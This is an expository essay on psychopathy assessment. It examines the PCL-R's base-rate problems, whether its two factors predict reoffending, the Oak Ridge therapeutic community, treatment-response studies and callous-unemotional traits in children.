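Suppose an employer gives this test to 1,000 applicants, 1.2% of whom are psychopathic, and a prison gives it to 1,000 inmates, 20% of whom are. The first figure is Sanz-García and colleagues' estimate from studies using the PCL-R or its screening version. The second is about the proportion in the Florida clips, where 18 of the 88 men scored 30 or more.

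| | 1,000 applicants (1.2%) | 1,000 prisoners (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychopathy | 12 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 9.6 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98.8 | 80 |
| Total flagged | 108.4 | 240 |
| Chance that a flagged person has psychopathy | 9% | 67% |
| People with psychopathy whom the test misses | 2.4 | 40 |

The test is equally accurate in both places. But the employer has 988 applicants without psychopathy, and wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces about eight times as many false alarms as there are true cases to find. The general formula is:

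chance that a flagged person has the condition = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The test would need a specificity of about 99% for even half of the flagged applicants to be psychopathic. If the employer gave the 108 flagged applicants a second, equally accurate test that made unrelated errors, about 44% of those who failed both would be psychopathic. But two personality questionnaires would probably make related errors, because an applicant who misunderstands or fakes one may well do the same with the other. Checking references and past conduct would give the employer a different kind of evidence.

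The test is much more useful in the prison, but a third of the prisoners it flags are not psychopathic. It also misses 40 who are, so a board would be wrong to assume that a man who passes is not psychopathic. The example also makes the test look better than it is by assuming that everyone either has psychopathy or doesn't. The traits vary by degree, and many of the "wrongly flagged" would be people just below an arbitrary cut-off.

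Falsely labelling someone a psychopath can do serious harm. An applicant might be refused a job because of a personality he doesn't have, and the label could contribute to years of extra detention for a prisoner. Pacific Standard mentions research suggesting that people think a defendant labelled psychopathic deserves harsher punishment.

The label is also hard to disprove by talking. If a prisoner with a false label is truly sorry and says so, a board that believes the label may take his apology as manipulation, and may think him a better actor the more sincere he seems.

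## Why past behaviour predicts reoffending better than lack of feeling

The PCL-R became influential in courts and parole hearings largely because people with high scores reoffend more often. A meta-analysis of 95 studies, covering 15,826 people in prisons and hospitals, compared those who later reoffended or broke an institution's rules with those who did not. On average, the first group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.55). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the first group will have the higher score about 65% of the time.

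A forecast of that quality could help a parole board, given how badly the interviewers in Pennsylvania did. But the total score combines emotional coldness with behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people reoffend because they lack guilt.

### Separating coldness from conduct

In the same meta-analysis, the gap was 0.60 for Factor 2 and 0.38 for Factor 1. The Factor 1 gap isn't trivial, but most of it may come from the correlation between the two factors. That correlation is about 0.5, so a group that scores 0.60 higher on Factor 2 should score about 0.30 higher on Factor 1 even if coldness has nothing to do with reoffending. This leaves a gap of only 0.08 on Factor 1 that Factor 2 doesn't explain. The same calculation in reverse leaves a gap of 0.41 on Factor 2.

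Glenn Walters's 2003 meta-analysis had found a similar pattern. Its correlations with violence, as reported by Camp, Skeem and colleagues in *Psychopathic Predators?* (2013), were 0.22 to 0.26 for Factor 2 and 0.12 to 0.18 for Factor 1. The difference was smaller in the soundest studies he could find. The four of these that followed violent reoffending in the community averaged 0.17 for Factor 2 and 0.13 for Factor 1. From those four alone, one could reasonably conclude that the factors are about equally useful, so the case for Factor 2 depends on how much each factor improves prediction when the other is already known.

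In *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior ...*, Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010) directly estimated each factor's unique effect, meaning what it predicts after allowing for the other. They pooled 32 effect sizes from samples totalling 10,555 people. The unique effect was 0.40 for Factor 2 and 0.11 for Factor 1. These are close to the 0.41 and 0.08 calculated above, although the larger meta-analysis also counted non-violent offences.

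The main purpose of the study was to test whether the effect of coldness depends on a person's impulsivity and history of trouble, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Coldness might make little difference in someone with a quiet life but make an impulsive man with a long history of trouble much more dangerous, because guilt would otherwise have held him back. An average across all offenders could hide this. Many descriptions of psychopathy assume an interaction when they treat the combination of traits as worse than their separate effects added together.

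Kennealy and colleagues found no interaction between coldness and antisocial history (*d* = 0.00). Coldness raised the risk of violence slightly, and by about the same proportion whether or not the person had a long antisocial history. They also estimated that Factor 2 alone would predict violence better than Factor 1 in 81% of studies, and better than any interaction in 96%. An average of zero doesn't rule out an interaction in some particular group, but an interaction large enough to matter to parole boards generally should have shown up in a sample of 10,555 people.

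### Daniel and Mark after release

Daniel, the swindler, and Mark, the burglar and car thief, both score 25 on the PCL-R. To turn the two effect sizes into chances of reoffending, suppose that prisoners average 8 on Factor 1 and 12 on Factor 2, with a standard deviation of 4 on each. Suppose also that 20% of men with average scores commit a violent offence after release. Camp and colleagues followed 47 released men for a year, and police arrested a similar share, 21%, for violence.

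Daniel scores 15 on Factor 1, which is 1.75 standard deviations above average, and 8 on Factor 2, which is one below. Mark is 0.75 below average on Factor 1 and 1.5 above it on Factor 2. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of *d* between violent and non-violent men means that each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds of violence by e^*d*. A chance of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25, so:

odds of violence = 0.25 × e^(0.11 × distance from average on Factor 1 + 0.40 × distance from average on Factor 2)

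| | Factor 2 score of 8 | Factor 2 score of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor 1 score of 5** | 13% | 30% (Mark) |
| **Factor 1 score of 15** | 17% (Daniel) | 36% |

Mark is a greater risk than Daniel, although he probably feels more guilt. A board that looked only at total scores would treat the two men alike. Mark's chance of violence would rise from 30% to 36% if he were as cold as Daniel, while Daniel's would rise from 17% to 36% if he had Mark's score on Factor 2.

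In the meta-analysis *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*, 39.3% of 155,925 offenders in the comparison groups reoffended in some way. With this higher base rate, the same formula gives Daniel a 34% chance of reoffending and Mark a 52% chance, assuming that the two effects are the same for crime in general as for violence. All these estimates are approximate, because the averages are invented and the formula treats each unique effect as a simple gap between two groups.

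Real prisoners with profiles like Daniel's and Mark's also differ. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical method to sort 215 violent offenders who left prison in Berlin between 1995 and 1998 into four groups. The 38 "callous-conning" men were high mainly on Factor 1, like Daniel, and the 57 "sociopathic" men were high mainly on Factor 2, like Mark. The two groups had almost the same average total PCL-R scores, at 18.2 and 17.4.

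Over about nine years, the odds of violent reoffending were four times as high for the sociopathic men as for the 105 men who scored low on everything. The callous-conning men had about twice the odds of the low scorers, but that difference was not statistically significant. For sexual offences, the callous-conning men were significantly more likely to reoffend than the low scorers, but the sociopathic men were not.

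A fourth group of 15 men scored high on both factors and had the highest risk, with nearly eight times the odds of violence. Lehmann and colleagues infer that Factor 1 adds risk. It may, but these men also had the highest average scores on both parts of Factor 2, which could explain their higher risk instead, and 15 men are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Lack of feeling within Factor 1

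Hare's later model divides Factor 1 into an interpersonal facet, for charm and manipulation, and an affective facet, for lack of remorse and empathy. It divides Factor 2 into facets for lifestyle and antisocial history. Only the affective facet comes close to measuring missing moral emotions. Factor 1 is a weak predictor of reoffending, and the affective facet often predicts it less well than the interpersonal facet does.

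*Predicting Institutional Violence* followed 114 prisoners in Mexico City for three months. The interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial facets all predicted violence, but the affective facet did not. The paper also describes an Argentine study by Jorge Folino, who followed 153 men for an average of three and a half years after release. Folino measured how often a man who committed a new violent offence scored higher than one who didn't, where 50% is chance. The results were 51% for the interpersonal facet, 53% for the affective facet, 61% for the lifestyle facet and 64% for the antisocial facet.

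Camp and colleagues gave 158 male prisoners both the PCL-R and the PPI, whose coldheartedness scale measures a lack of social emotions such as guilt and empathy. Scores on that scale had a correlation of 0.00 with serious violence over the next 90 days, −0.01 with verbal or physical aggression that the prison recorded over a year, and −0.14 with arrests for violence after release. Only about 14 men committed serious violence in those 90 days, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign that the least compassionate prisoners were the most violent.

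Studies of young offenders show the same pattern. *The four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist, Youth Version and recidivism* (2023) pooled 16 samples from studies that followed people over time. Only the lifestyle and antisocial facets significantly predicted reoffending. Their correlations with violent reoffending were 0.17 and 0.24, respectively. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a 2026 review, describes another meta-analysis that linked juvenile delinquency more strongly to impulsivity than to callous-unemotional traits.

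### What the checklist adds to ordinary risk tools

If measuring lack of guilt made the PCL-R especially good at predicting danger, it should outperform tools that ignore feelings. The Canadian government commissioned a comparison, *Assessing the Utility of Risk Assessment Tools and Personality Measures ...* (Campbell, French and Gendreau, 2007). It included only studies that assessed adults first and then followed them, for at least six months when the outcome was reoffending.

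The five most studied instruments predicted violent reoffending about equally well. Effect sizes, on roughly the same scale as correlations, ranged from 0.22 to 0.32, and the PCL-R did not stand out. The highest was for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a statistical tool built from the characteristics that best predicted violence in a group of Canadian offenders. *The Prediction of Violence in Adult Offenders* (2009), a later version of the comparison, drew on 88 studies published from 1980 to 2006.

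In *The efficacy of violence prediction*, Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) compared nine tools used to predict violence, along with their subscales. Nearly all of them predicted violence moderately well, but Factor 1 of the Psychopathy Checklist, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as lack of remorse, did no better than chance among men.

Some of the tools in these comparisons include the PCL-R, so they are not fully separate from it. The original Violence Risk Appraisal Guide used the total PCL-R score as one of its 12 items. When its developers revised the guide in 2013, they kept only the PCL-R's antisocial facet, partly to simplify the scoring. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies, the revised guide ranked a violent reoffender above a non-reoffender 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the original in earlier research. The developers changed other things too, so this doesn't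 prove that the discarded facets were useless, but the guide evidently predicts violent reoffending about as well without them.

Researchers have tried something similar with the HCR-20, one of the tools California used for prisoners serving life sentences. Leaving out its psychopathy item did not make the tool less accurate across 34 samples. In seven datasets that allowed a direct comparison, the shortened HCR-20 improved on the PCL-R's predictions, but the PCL-R did not improve on the HCR-20's.

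*A Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Psychopathy Checklist and Risk Assessment Instrument Scores* suggests why past behaviour predicts reoffending better than lack of feeling. Factor 2 of the checklist, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, correlates at 0.70 or more with many risk tools, so an assessor who already has one of those tools may learn little from it. Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as lack of remorse, overlaps with them much less. It therefore adds information about a person, but apparently not much about whether he will reoffend.

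### Why conduct says more than coldness

Four of the Factor 2 items record earlier trouble fairly directly: early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked release and variety of offences. Past behaviour is usually the best guide to similar behaviour in future. Someone who has burgled houses for twenty years knows how to do it, knows who buys stolen goods, and has repeatedly decided it is worth the risk.

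The rest of Factor 2 covers traits that help to produce such a record. Camp and colleagues point out that the scale picks up anger, antagonism and impulsiveness, which raise the risk of violence even in people who are not psychopathic. Mark may feel awful about hitting someone and still do it the next time he is drunk and insulted, because he feels guilty only afterwards.

Circumstances also matter. Lehmann and colleagues rated their Berlin offenders on a tool that covers employment, friends and other practical problems. The sociopathic men did much worse than the callous-conning men on education and work (*d* = 1.31), criminal companions (0.97), and alcohol and drugs (0.95). The callous-conning men were almost identical to the low scorers on all three. But the callous-conning men had the most pro-criminal attitudes of any group, so respect for the law can't explain their lower rate of violence.

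Coldness removes one reason not to hurt people, but a man who feels no guilt still has to want something and think that crime is a good way to get it. If he has a job, sober friends and some patience, he may seldom be in a situation where guilt would have changed what he did. Factor 2 was also the one linked to fewer fair returns in the Austrian trust game, which involved no crime.

Risk factors such as drinking, unemployment and bad company can change, but people often imagine psychopaths as permanently dangerous, and a label that refers to a missing emotion encourages the idea. Campbell and colleagues advise choosing a risk tool partly for how well it identifies problems that treatment could address and tracks improvement. A criminal record can't show improvement, because it never gets shorter. Camp and colleagues add that a court may respond differently to the same risk depending on whether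 an expert attributes it to "disinhibition" or to "psychopathy".

### Violence for gain

Hare has described psychopaths as predators who use charm and violence to get what they want. If he is right, coldness might predict instrumental violence, such as beating someone up for his wallet, even if it doesn't predict violence in general. Psychologists distinguish this from reactive violence, such as hitting someone in anger. They usually expect cold people to commit instrumental violence and impulsive people to commit reactive violence.

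Camp and colleagues expected this too. They asked the prisoners about the three most serious fights of their lives, checked the files, and rated the motives. Different interviewers had scored the PCL-R about three months earlier, so the ratings of personality and motive were independent.

Most of the violence was reactive. Instrumental violence was unexpectedly associated with Factor 2 rather than Factor 1. The partial correlations were 0.21 for Factor 2 and 0.05 for Factor 1. Men with high Factor 2 scores were more likely to have fought for money, drugs or goods. Those with high Factor 1 scores differed mainly in being less likely to have fought out of fear.

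One plausible reason is that a long criminal career includes robberies, and burglaries that turn violent when somebody comes home. A cold man with a short record has been in fewer of these situations. However, the difference between the two factors' correlations was not statistically significant, and several earlier studies had linked instrumental violence to Factor 1. Camp and colleagues suspect that those studies partly measured the same thing twice, because the PCL-R's scoring instructions for Factor 1 mention cold-blooded murder and schemes for personal gain. But later work summarised in *Predicting Institutional Violence* again linked the interpersonal facet to instrumental violence and the lifestyle facet to reactive violence, so the question is still open.

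### Is the prediction circular?

Using a scale that counts past crimes to predict new ones isn't circular, because a burglary in 2015 doesn't guarantee another in 2025. Relating the checklist only to a person's criminal history would have been circular, so the meta-analysis of 95 studies excluded research that did this. A rater who knows that a man has reoffended might still score him higher. In studies that reported the separate factors, the gap in total scores was 0.72 when raters could have known the outcome and 0.54 when they had scored people beforehand. Studies that reported only totals showed the opposite pattern, so it is hard to tell how much knowing the outcome matters.

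Past crimes help to predict later ones, but scales that leave out crime can also predict it. The PPI doesn't ask about crimes, yet its scale for impulsive antisociality correlated at 0.24 with serious violence in Camp and colleagues' study. (One of the researchers helped to develop the PPI and receives royalties from its revised version.) In the research on young offenders, the lifestyle facet predicted violence without the antisocial facet, though less strongly.

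The objection is a bigger problem for explanations than for forecasts. If an expert calls Mark a psychopath partly because he keeps offending, saying that he keeps offending because he is a psychopath explains nothing. A parole board can use a forecast without an explanation, but it needs to know that the forecast rests largely on what Mark has done, most of which is already in his file.

### Prisoners and hidden crimes

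Nearly all of this research is on people already convicted of crimes or detained in hospitals. Correlations shrink when the people in a sample vary less on the trait being measured. For example, if prisoners' Factor 1 scores had 70% of the spread found in the general public, a correlation of 0.18 in the general public would appear as 0.13 among prisoners. Coldness could therefore matter more in the general public than it seems to in prison.

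This is a fair point, but it applies at least as much to Factor 2. Courts imprison people for what they did, so prisoners should be more alike in their conduct than in their feelings, and prison studies should understate the effect of Factor 2 more than that of Factor 1. Berluti and colleagues' survey of American adults linked crime to disinhibition but not to meanness, so it also gives no sign that coldness matters more outside prison.

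Undetected crime is a more serious problem, because official records show only who was caught, and a good liar may be caught less often. Suppose Daniel and Mark each commit ten offences, and the police solve one of Daniel's and five of Mark's. A study based on convictions would make Mark look five times as active. Factor 2 predicts reoffending better in studies with longer follow-ups, possibly because repeat offenders eventually get caught. But a fraudster whose victims never complain could stay out of the records indefinitely.

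Interviews can uncover some of what the records miss. Camp and colleagues used both interviews and records to measure serious violence over 90 days, and the two PCL-R factors predicted it about equally well, with correlations of 0.14 for Factor 1 and 0.12 for Factor 2. The correlations with arrests were 0.09 for Factor 1 and 0.19 for Factor 2. We would expect this difference if cold men were better at avoiding arrest, but it could easily be chance, because so few men in either analysis were violent. Most of the violence in the first analysis also happened in prison, where the people who get into fights may differ from those who do so outside. Interviews wouldn't settle the matter either, since men who can deceive the police can also deceive researchers.

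The low recorded reoffending of cold offenders therefore partly reflects how often they get caught. This probably affects the figures less for serious assaults, which usually leave a victim who knows something has happened, than for thefts and frauds that nobody notices.

### Planned and financial offences

The meta-analyses mostly count violence or reoffending of any kind. For most prison populations, reoffending of any kind consists largely of thefts, drug offences and breaches of release conditions, which men like Mark often commit. A finding about such men may not hold for offences that require patience and a convincing manner, such as a ten-year fraud, which impulsiveness might even hinder.

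The Berlin results on sexual offences suggest that the factor that matters most may differ between crimes. If Factor 1 predicts fraud, studies dominated by burglaries and assaults might not show it. Daniel has never been known for violence, but the 17% in the table is his chance of violence, not his chance of stealing from a pensioner. There is much less research on fraudsters and white-collar offenders.

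### People without a record

A behavioural record can only help in judging someone who has one. A parole board can learn a lot from Mark's record. But a pensioner who looked Daniel up while his offending was still undetected would have found nothing, and a low Factor 2 score would have made him look safer than most.

A clean record is good evidence when misconduct would probably have left a trace. A prisoner who has gone five years without a fight, on a wing where officers record every fight, has shown that he can avoid fighting there. A financial adviser with no complaints against him may be honest, or his clients may not have checked their accounts.

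## Treatment programmes and the value of good behaviour in them

Staff in a treatment programme note whether a prisoner attends, does his homework and treats the other men decently. This gives a parole board a new record of his conduct, but he usually knows that the board may read it. A Canadian hospital produced the most famous evidence that a board can't trust progress a prisoner makes in front of people who can help him get out, at least when he scores high on psychopathy.

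### The therapeutic community at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), a judgment on a lawsuit by former patients, describes how its treatment programme began. Until the 1960s most patients stayed for life, and treatment consisted largely of sedatives and electric shocks that made them easier to manage. A new superintendent, Barry Boyd, wanted to give them a chance of release, and in 1965 he hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker. The two men thought they lacked the resources for ordinary psychotherapy, so Barker set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share decisions and treat one another. The British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones had pioneered the idea in London.

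Barker's version was most active from 1968 to 1978. According to Olver's 2016 review, *Treatment of psychopathic offenders*, groups of men typically spent 80 hours a week locked in small rooms, where they discussed their problems and confronted one another with little staff contact. They also took hallucinogens and sedatives, often at the direction of other patients, to break down their defences. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) adds that patients had to spend up to two weeks naked in a "total encounter capsule", fed through tubes in the walls. Nobody could drop out, and men who didn't cooperate went to a disciplinary programme.

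All this was supposed to develop empathy and a sense of responsibility for others. People at the time thought it worked. Thornton and Blud quote a Canadian government report on Oak Ridge: "Here psychopaths are treated with success."

*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with 146 untreated men matched on age, current offence and criminal history. Most of the untreated men had gone to prison instead. The researchers scored everyone on the PCL-R from old files, then searched police and hospital records covering an average of ten years after release.

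| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **High psychopathy scores** | | |
| New violent offence | 77% | 55% |
| Any new offence | 87% | 90% |
| **Lower psychopathy scores** | | |
| New violent offence | 22% | 39% |
| Any new offence | 44% | 58% |

Treated men with lower psychopathy scores were less likely than untreated ones to reoffend at all, and less likely to reoffend violently. Nearly all the men with high scores reoffended with or without treatment, but the treated men were much more likely to reoffend violently.

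### Whether therapy taught manipulation

Hare and others concluded that therapy can make psychopaths worse. On this reading, men who spent years talking about feelings learned what other people fear and what they want to hear, but didn't care about them any more than before. The programme would have made someone like Daniel better at manipulating people.

An English study by Hare and three colleagues, published in 2000, seemed to support this. According to Skeem and colleagues, it followed 278 men in seven prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. Total PCL-R scores made no difference to the effect of the courses. But among men with high Factor 1 scores, 86% of those who took a course reoffended, compared with 59% of those who didn't. However, the researchers found a similar pattern for educational and vocational courses, which seem unlikely to teach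 men how to exploit people.

The Oak Ridge figures don't fit the manipulation theory especially well either. Better manipulators should commit more fraud or talk their way out of more charges, but the treated high scorers were convicted of more violence, which seldom requires insight into anyone's feelings.

A simpler possibility is that the high scorers went through a harsher programme than the other men. Skeem and colleagues point out that staff sent the high scorers to the disciplinary programme and put them in seclusion more often, and that men who received more of these punishments reoffended more. The punishment, or the therapy they missed because of it, may have made them more violent, or the most violent men may have been punished most and would have reoffended anyway. Nobody seems to have tested whether the harmful effect remains after controlling for discipline.

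The study's design leaves other doubts. The researchers did not assign men to treatment at random, and matching on age and offences can't remove every difference between hospital patients and prisoners, such as rates of mental illness. However, to explain these results, selection bias would have to work in opposite directions for high and low scorers, which is possible but less likely than a bias that makes treatment look better or worse for everyone. The researchers also scored the PCL-R from files, which tend to understate charm and coldness. This probably put some cold men in the lower group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

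Even if the harm was real, we can infer little from it about ordinary therapy. Olver notes that intensive prison programmes now provide 10 to 15 hours a week for eight or nine months, or about 500 hours. At 80 hours a week, an Oak Ridge patient reached 500 hours in less than seven weeks and could have had more than 8,000 in two years. He also spent little of that time with trained staff, who might have taught him to control his temper or hold down a job.

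Morgan later ruled in favour of 28 former patients who had sued Ontario, Barker and his successor Gary Maier over the programme. northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020) quotes his finding that degrading the patients was "part of the design". According to Blaney McMurtry's *Court Of Appeal Summaries* (2022), an appeal court agreed that the doctors and the province had breached their duty to the patients, but overturned Morgan's ruling that the doctors had committed assault and battery. McKiernan's *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients* (2022) reports awards of between $1,000 and $2.7 million.

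Rice and colleagues concluded only that this kind of therapeutic community was wrong for serious psychopaths, but others often cited the study as proof that no treatment could work.

### When good behaviour looked like a warning

Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, asked whether offenders' behaviour in a treatment programme predicts their behaviour afterwards. They studied 283 sexual offenders treated at Warkworth, a medium-security prison in Ontario, and rated each man's behaviour in sessions, the quality of his homework, his motivation and how much he had changed. They expected men who did well to reoffend less.

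Men in the Warkworth programme who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were the most likely to commit a serious new offence. Later accounts put their risk at either almost four times or more than five times that of the other men. The researchers thought that these offenders had manipulated the therapists and then used the same skill on victims. The finding was alarming after Oak Ridge because the Warkworth programme was conventional. It also suggested that parole boards should be suspicious of good treatment reports for high scorers.

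Seto and Barbaree split the sample near the middle, so a man needed only 15 points on the PCL-R to be labelled "high on psychopathy". The average was 17 in the English prisons and 19 among the Oak Ridge men, so many of the supposed master manipulators must have been fairly ordinary prisoners. The follow-up after release, which Olver says covered 224 men, lasted only 32 months.

Barbaree studied the same men again in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), with 62 months of follow-up and more complete records from a national police database, and the effect disappeared. Among the higher scorers, 34% of those who had behaved well committed a new violent offence, compared with 30% of those who had behaved badly. The first result may have been due to chance or to offences missing from the earlier records.

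In *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism* (2006), Langton, Barbaree and colleagues expanded the sample to 418 men, followed them for an average of five years and raised the cut-off for a high score to 25. This time the high scorers who had responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner than the others. Olver puts their rate at about double and suggests that the programme reduced reoffending among high scorers who did well in it.

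That goes too far, because the study had no untreated group. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Langton and colleagues left out the men who hadn't finished the programme. This may be because a smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect. But the poor ratings may also have mostly identified men who quit or were expelled, in which case a board could learn as much by asking whether a man finished.

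Barbaree's longer follow-up did not support the claim that good behaviour in treatment is a bad sign. Psychopathy scores still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment no longer did, either for the high scorers or for the sample as a whole. A good report on someone's homework and motivation is therefore no reason to fear him and not much reason to release him. This seems to apply to sexual offenders in general, not just to those who lack guilt.

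### Evidence that people change

Randall Salekin's 2002 review of treatments for psychopathy was more optimistic. It found that about 62% of patients benefited, although the rate for therapeutic communities was only 25%, barely above the 20% for people who got no treatment. Olver points out that only eight of the 42 studies had an untreated group, and that some counted a patient as improved if he showed more empathy or a greater capacity for guilt. A manipulative patient could fake either, so better evidence has to come from what patients did after treatment.

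Skeem and colleagues studied violence among 871 people who had recently left psychiatric wards in three American states. On a 12-item version of the checklist, 195 patients scored high enough to count as at least potentially psychopathic. Interviewers saw each patient every ten weeks for a year. They also questioned a relative or friend, and the researchers checked arrest records, so they didn't have to rely on the patients' own accounts.

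Among potentially psychopathic patients, 6% of those who attended seven or more treatment sessions in the first ten weeks were violent in the next ten, compared with 23% of those who attended six or fewer. Attending one to six sessions was no better than attending none. In the whole sample, neither psychopathic traits overall nor the emotional traits alone significantly weakened the link between treatment and less violence.

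These were ordinary outpatients who chose whether to attend, so the result could reflect differences between those who came and those who didn't. For example, someone who is using drugs again may miss appointments and also get into more fights. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating each patient's chance of attending at least seven sessions from characteristics such as education, employment and drug problems. This adjustment reduced the odds ratio for violence from 4.8 to 3.6. The researchers call the adjusted result statistically significant, but the test statistic they report corresponds to p = 0.07 on the usual two-sided test.

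The percentages also come from small numbers of patients. The 6% is two violent patients out of 34, and three more would have made it 15%. The gap was smaller in the next two periods and gone by the last. These problems don't justify dismissing the study, but it is weak evidence that treatment caused the difference.

Olver, Wong and their colleagues used a different measure of progress in their studies of prisoners. Raters used the Violence Risk Scale, or a version of it for sexual offenders, to score changeable problems linked to crime, such as antisocial attitudes and substance abuse. A man's change score measures how much these problems improved during treatment.

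Researchers followed 156 sexual offenders from a programme in Saskatoon for about ten years after release. Among those who scored 25 or more on the PCL-R, men who had improved more during treatment were less likely to be violent afterwards (r = −0.40). Researchers also followed 152 violent offenders from another programme, whose average PCL-R score was 26, for about five years. Among men with the same PCL-R score, each extra point of improvement was associated with a 10% lower rate of new violent offences. This implies that a man who improved by five points would have a rate about 41% lower than one who didn't improve (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

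The raters worked from files, much of which staff would have written, so a man who fooled the staff could have earned a high change score. But higher change scores predicted less violence, which they shouldn't have done if many men had fooled the staff. In the second programme, the men with the most callous and unemotional traits also showed the least change, though they should have shown the most if they were good at faking it. Such men seem to fail visibly in treatment more often than they fake success.

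It's less clear that the programmes caused the improvement. A man who had already decided to give up crime might change more in treatment, but he might also have reoffended less even without it. Wong and colleagues compared 32 high scorers who had completed the violence programme with 32 similar untreated men. The groups differed little in how many men reoffended, how soon, or how many convictions they got. But the treated men's prison sentences added up to only a little over half as much time, which suggests that their new crimes were less serious. This is encouraging, though it was one favourable result among several outcomes in a small study. Olver was also reviewing work that he and Wong had done.

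A study by Jan Looman and colleagues of 99 sexual offenders in another Canadian programme suggests that the value of staff judgements depends on what staff are judging. Among the high scorers, those who staff thought had made good progress reoffended as often as the rest. But of the 20 high scorers whose risk staff thought had fallen, 30% committed a new violent offence, compared with 50% of the other 22. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the results from Saskatoon.

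Wong therefore recommends that therapists treat the problems associated with Factor 2, such as drinking and criminal friends, and not try to make cold men warmer. They still have to manage Factor 1 traits, because a man who threatens the group or sets staff against each other may not stay in the programme long enough to benefit. High scorers drop out more often, but 73% of those in the Saskatoon programme for sexual offenders finished it.

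### When good conduct is informative

Good conduct helps a parole board judge risk only if men who will reoffend are less likely to show it than men who won't. Suppose that 40% of a group of high scorers will commit a violent offence after release. If 80% of these men behave well in therapy sessions, and so do 90% of the others, good behaviour lowers a man's estimated risk only from 40% to 37%. Suppose instead that the test is staying sober and employed through a year of gradual release, and that 20% of the future offenders and 60% of the others pass. Passing would lower the estimate from 40% to 18%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a board should care more about how hard a behaviour is for future offenders than about how good it looks.

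Good conduct is harder to fake over a long period, especially for impulsive people. Mark could be polite for an afternoon, but if he gets through eight months of group sessions without a fight, something has probably changed. Daniel scores low on impulsivity and high on charm, and he might enjoy the sessions, so the length of a programme alone is a poor test of him.

The sacrifice that good behaviour requires also depends on the person. Giving up drink and old friends is a large sacrifice for Mark. Daniel gives up nothing by talking about remorse, but he would lose money and opportunities if he repaid the pensioners or let someone inspect his bank accounts for years. Even if he did these things only to get parole, the pensioners would have their money back and a new fraud would be harder to hide.

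Good behaviour in front of staff is useful evidence of how a man will behave under similar supervision, but much less useful if the supervision is about to end. Programmes can find out more by releasing him in stages and using drug tests and reports from employers and the police, instead of asking his therapist about his progress.

A programme can also look more successful at the time than it turns out to be. Oak Ridge impressed a government while it was running, but ten years of police and hospital records later showed that many of its patients had done worse than men sent to prison.

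## Young people with callous-unemotional traits

Oak Ridge tried to give grown men feelings they seemed to lack. Other programmes start much earlier, some with three-year-olds, in the hope that children are easier to change. Their staff can try to develop a child's guilt and empathy, or reward good behaviour so that he behaves well whatever he feels.

### Identifying the traits

Callous-unemotional traits entered the DSM in 2013, when its fifth edition (DSM-5) introduced the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions", which clinicians can add to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. Conduct disorder is the diagnosis for children who persistently attack people, steal, lie or break serious rules. *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) lists the specifier's four signs: lack of remorse or guilt, lack of empathy, lack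 of concern about doing badly at school or elsewhere, and shallow emotion. A child must show at least two for a year or more, in several relationships or settings.

Clinicians can't rely on the child's own account alone. As *The prospective usefulness of callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder* points out, the DSM-5 also requires reports from people who have known the child for a long time. Parents often fill in the 24-item Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which covers, for example, whether the child feels guilty after doing something wrong. Like PCL-R raters, parents have to infer feelings from what they see, and they don't always agree. In Fleming and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation between mothers' and fathers' scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.78.

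The Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE) is a newer method in which a clinician interviews the child and a parent and scores each sign from 0 to 2. *CAPE for measuring callous-unemotional traits in disadvantaged families* tested it with 34 high-risk families and found that 21% of the children, all of them boys, qualified for the specifier. Researchers are still testing how well the method works. Wolters, Eichler and Kratz published their plan for testing a German version, *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)*, in July 2026.

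The specifier applies only to children who already have conduct disorder, so Daniel, who scores 0 for early behaviour problems and juvenile delinquency, would never have qualified. Mark may well have had conduct disorder at thirteen, but he seems to feel some guilt, so he might not have qualified either. Because the specifier picks out children who are both cold and badly behaved, research on them may not apply to a cold child who stays out of trouble.

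### How many children stay callous

*The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity* gives correlations of 0.27 to 0.84 between young people's callous-unemotional scores at different ages. *Clinical Characteristics of Preschool Children with Oppositional Defiant Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits* gives an average correlation of 0.59 for preschoolers whose parents rated them twice, six months to two years apart. Its own teacher ratings showed only low to moderate stability, partly because most of the children had a different teacher each time.

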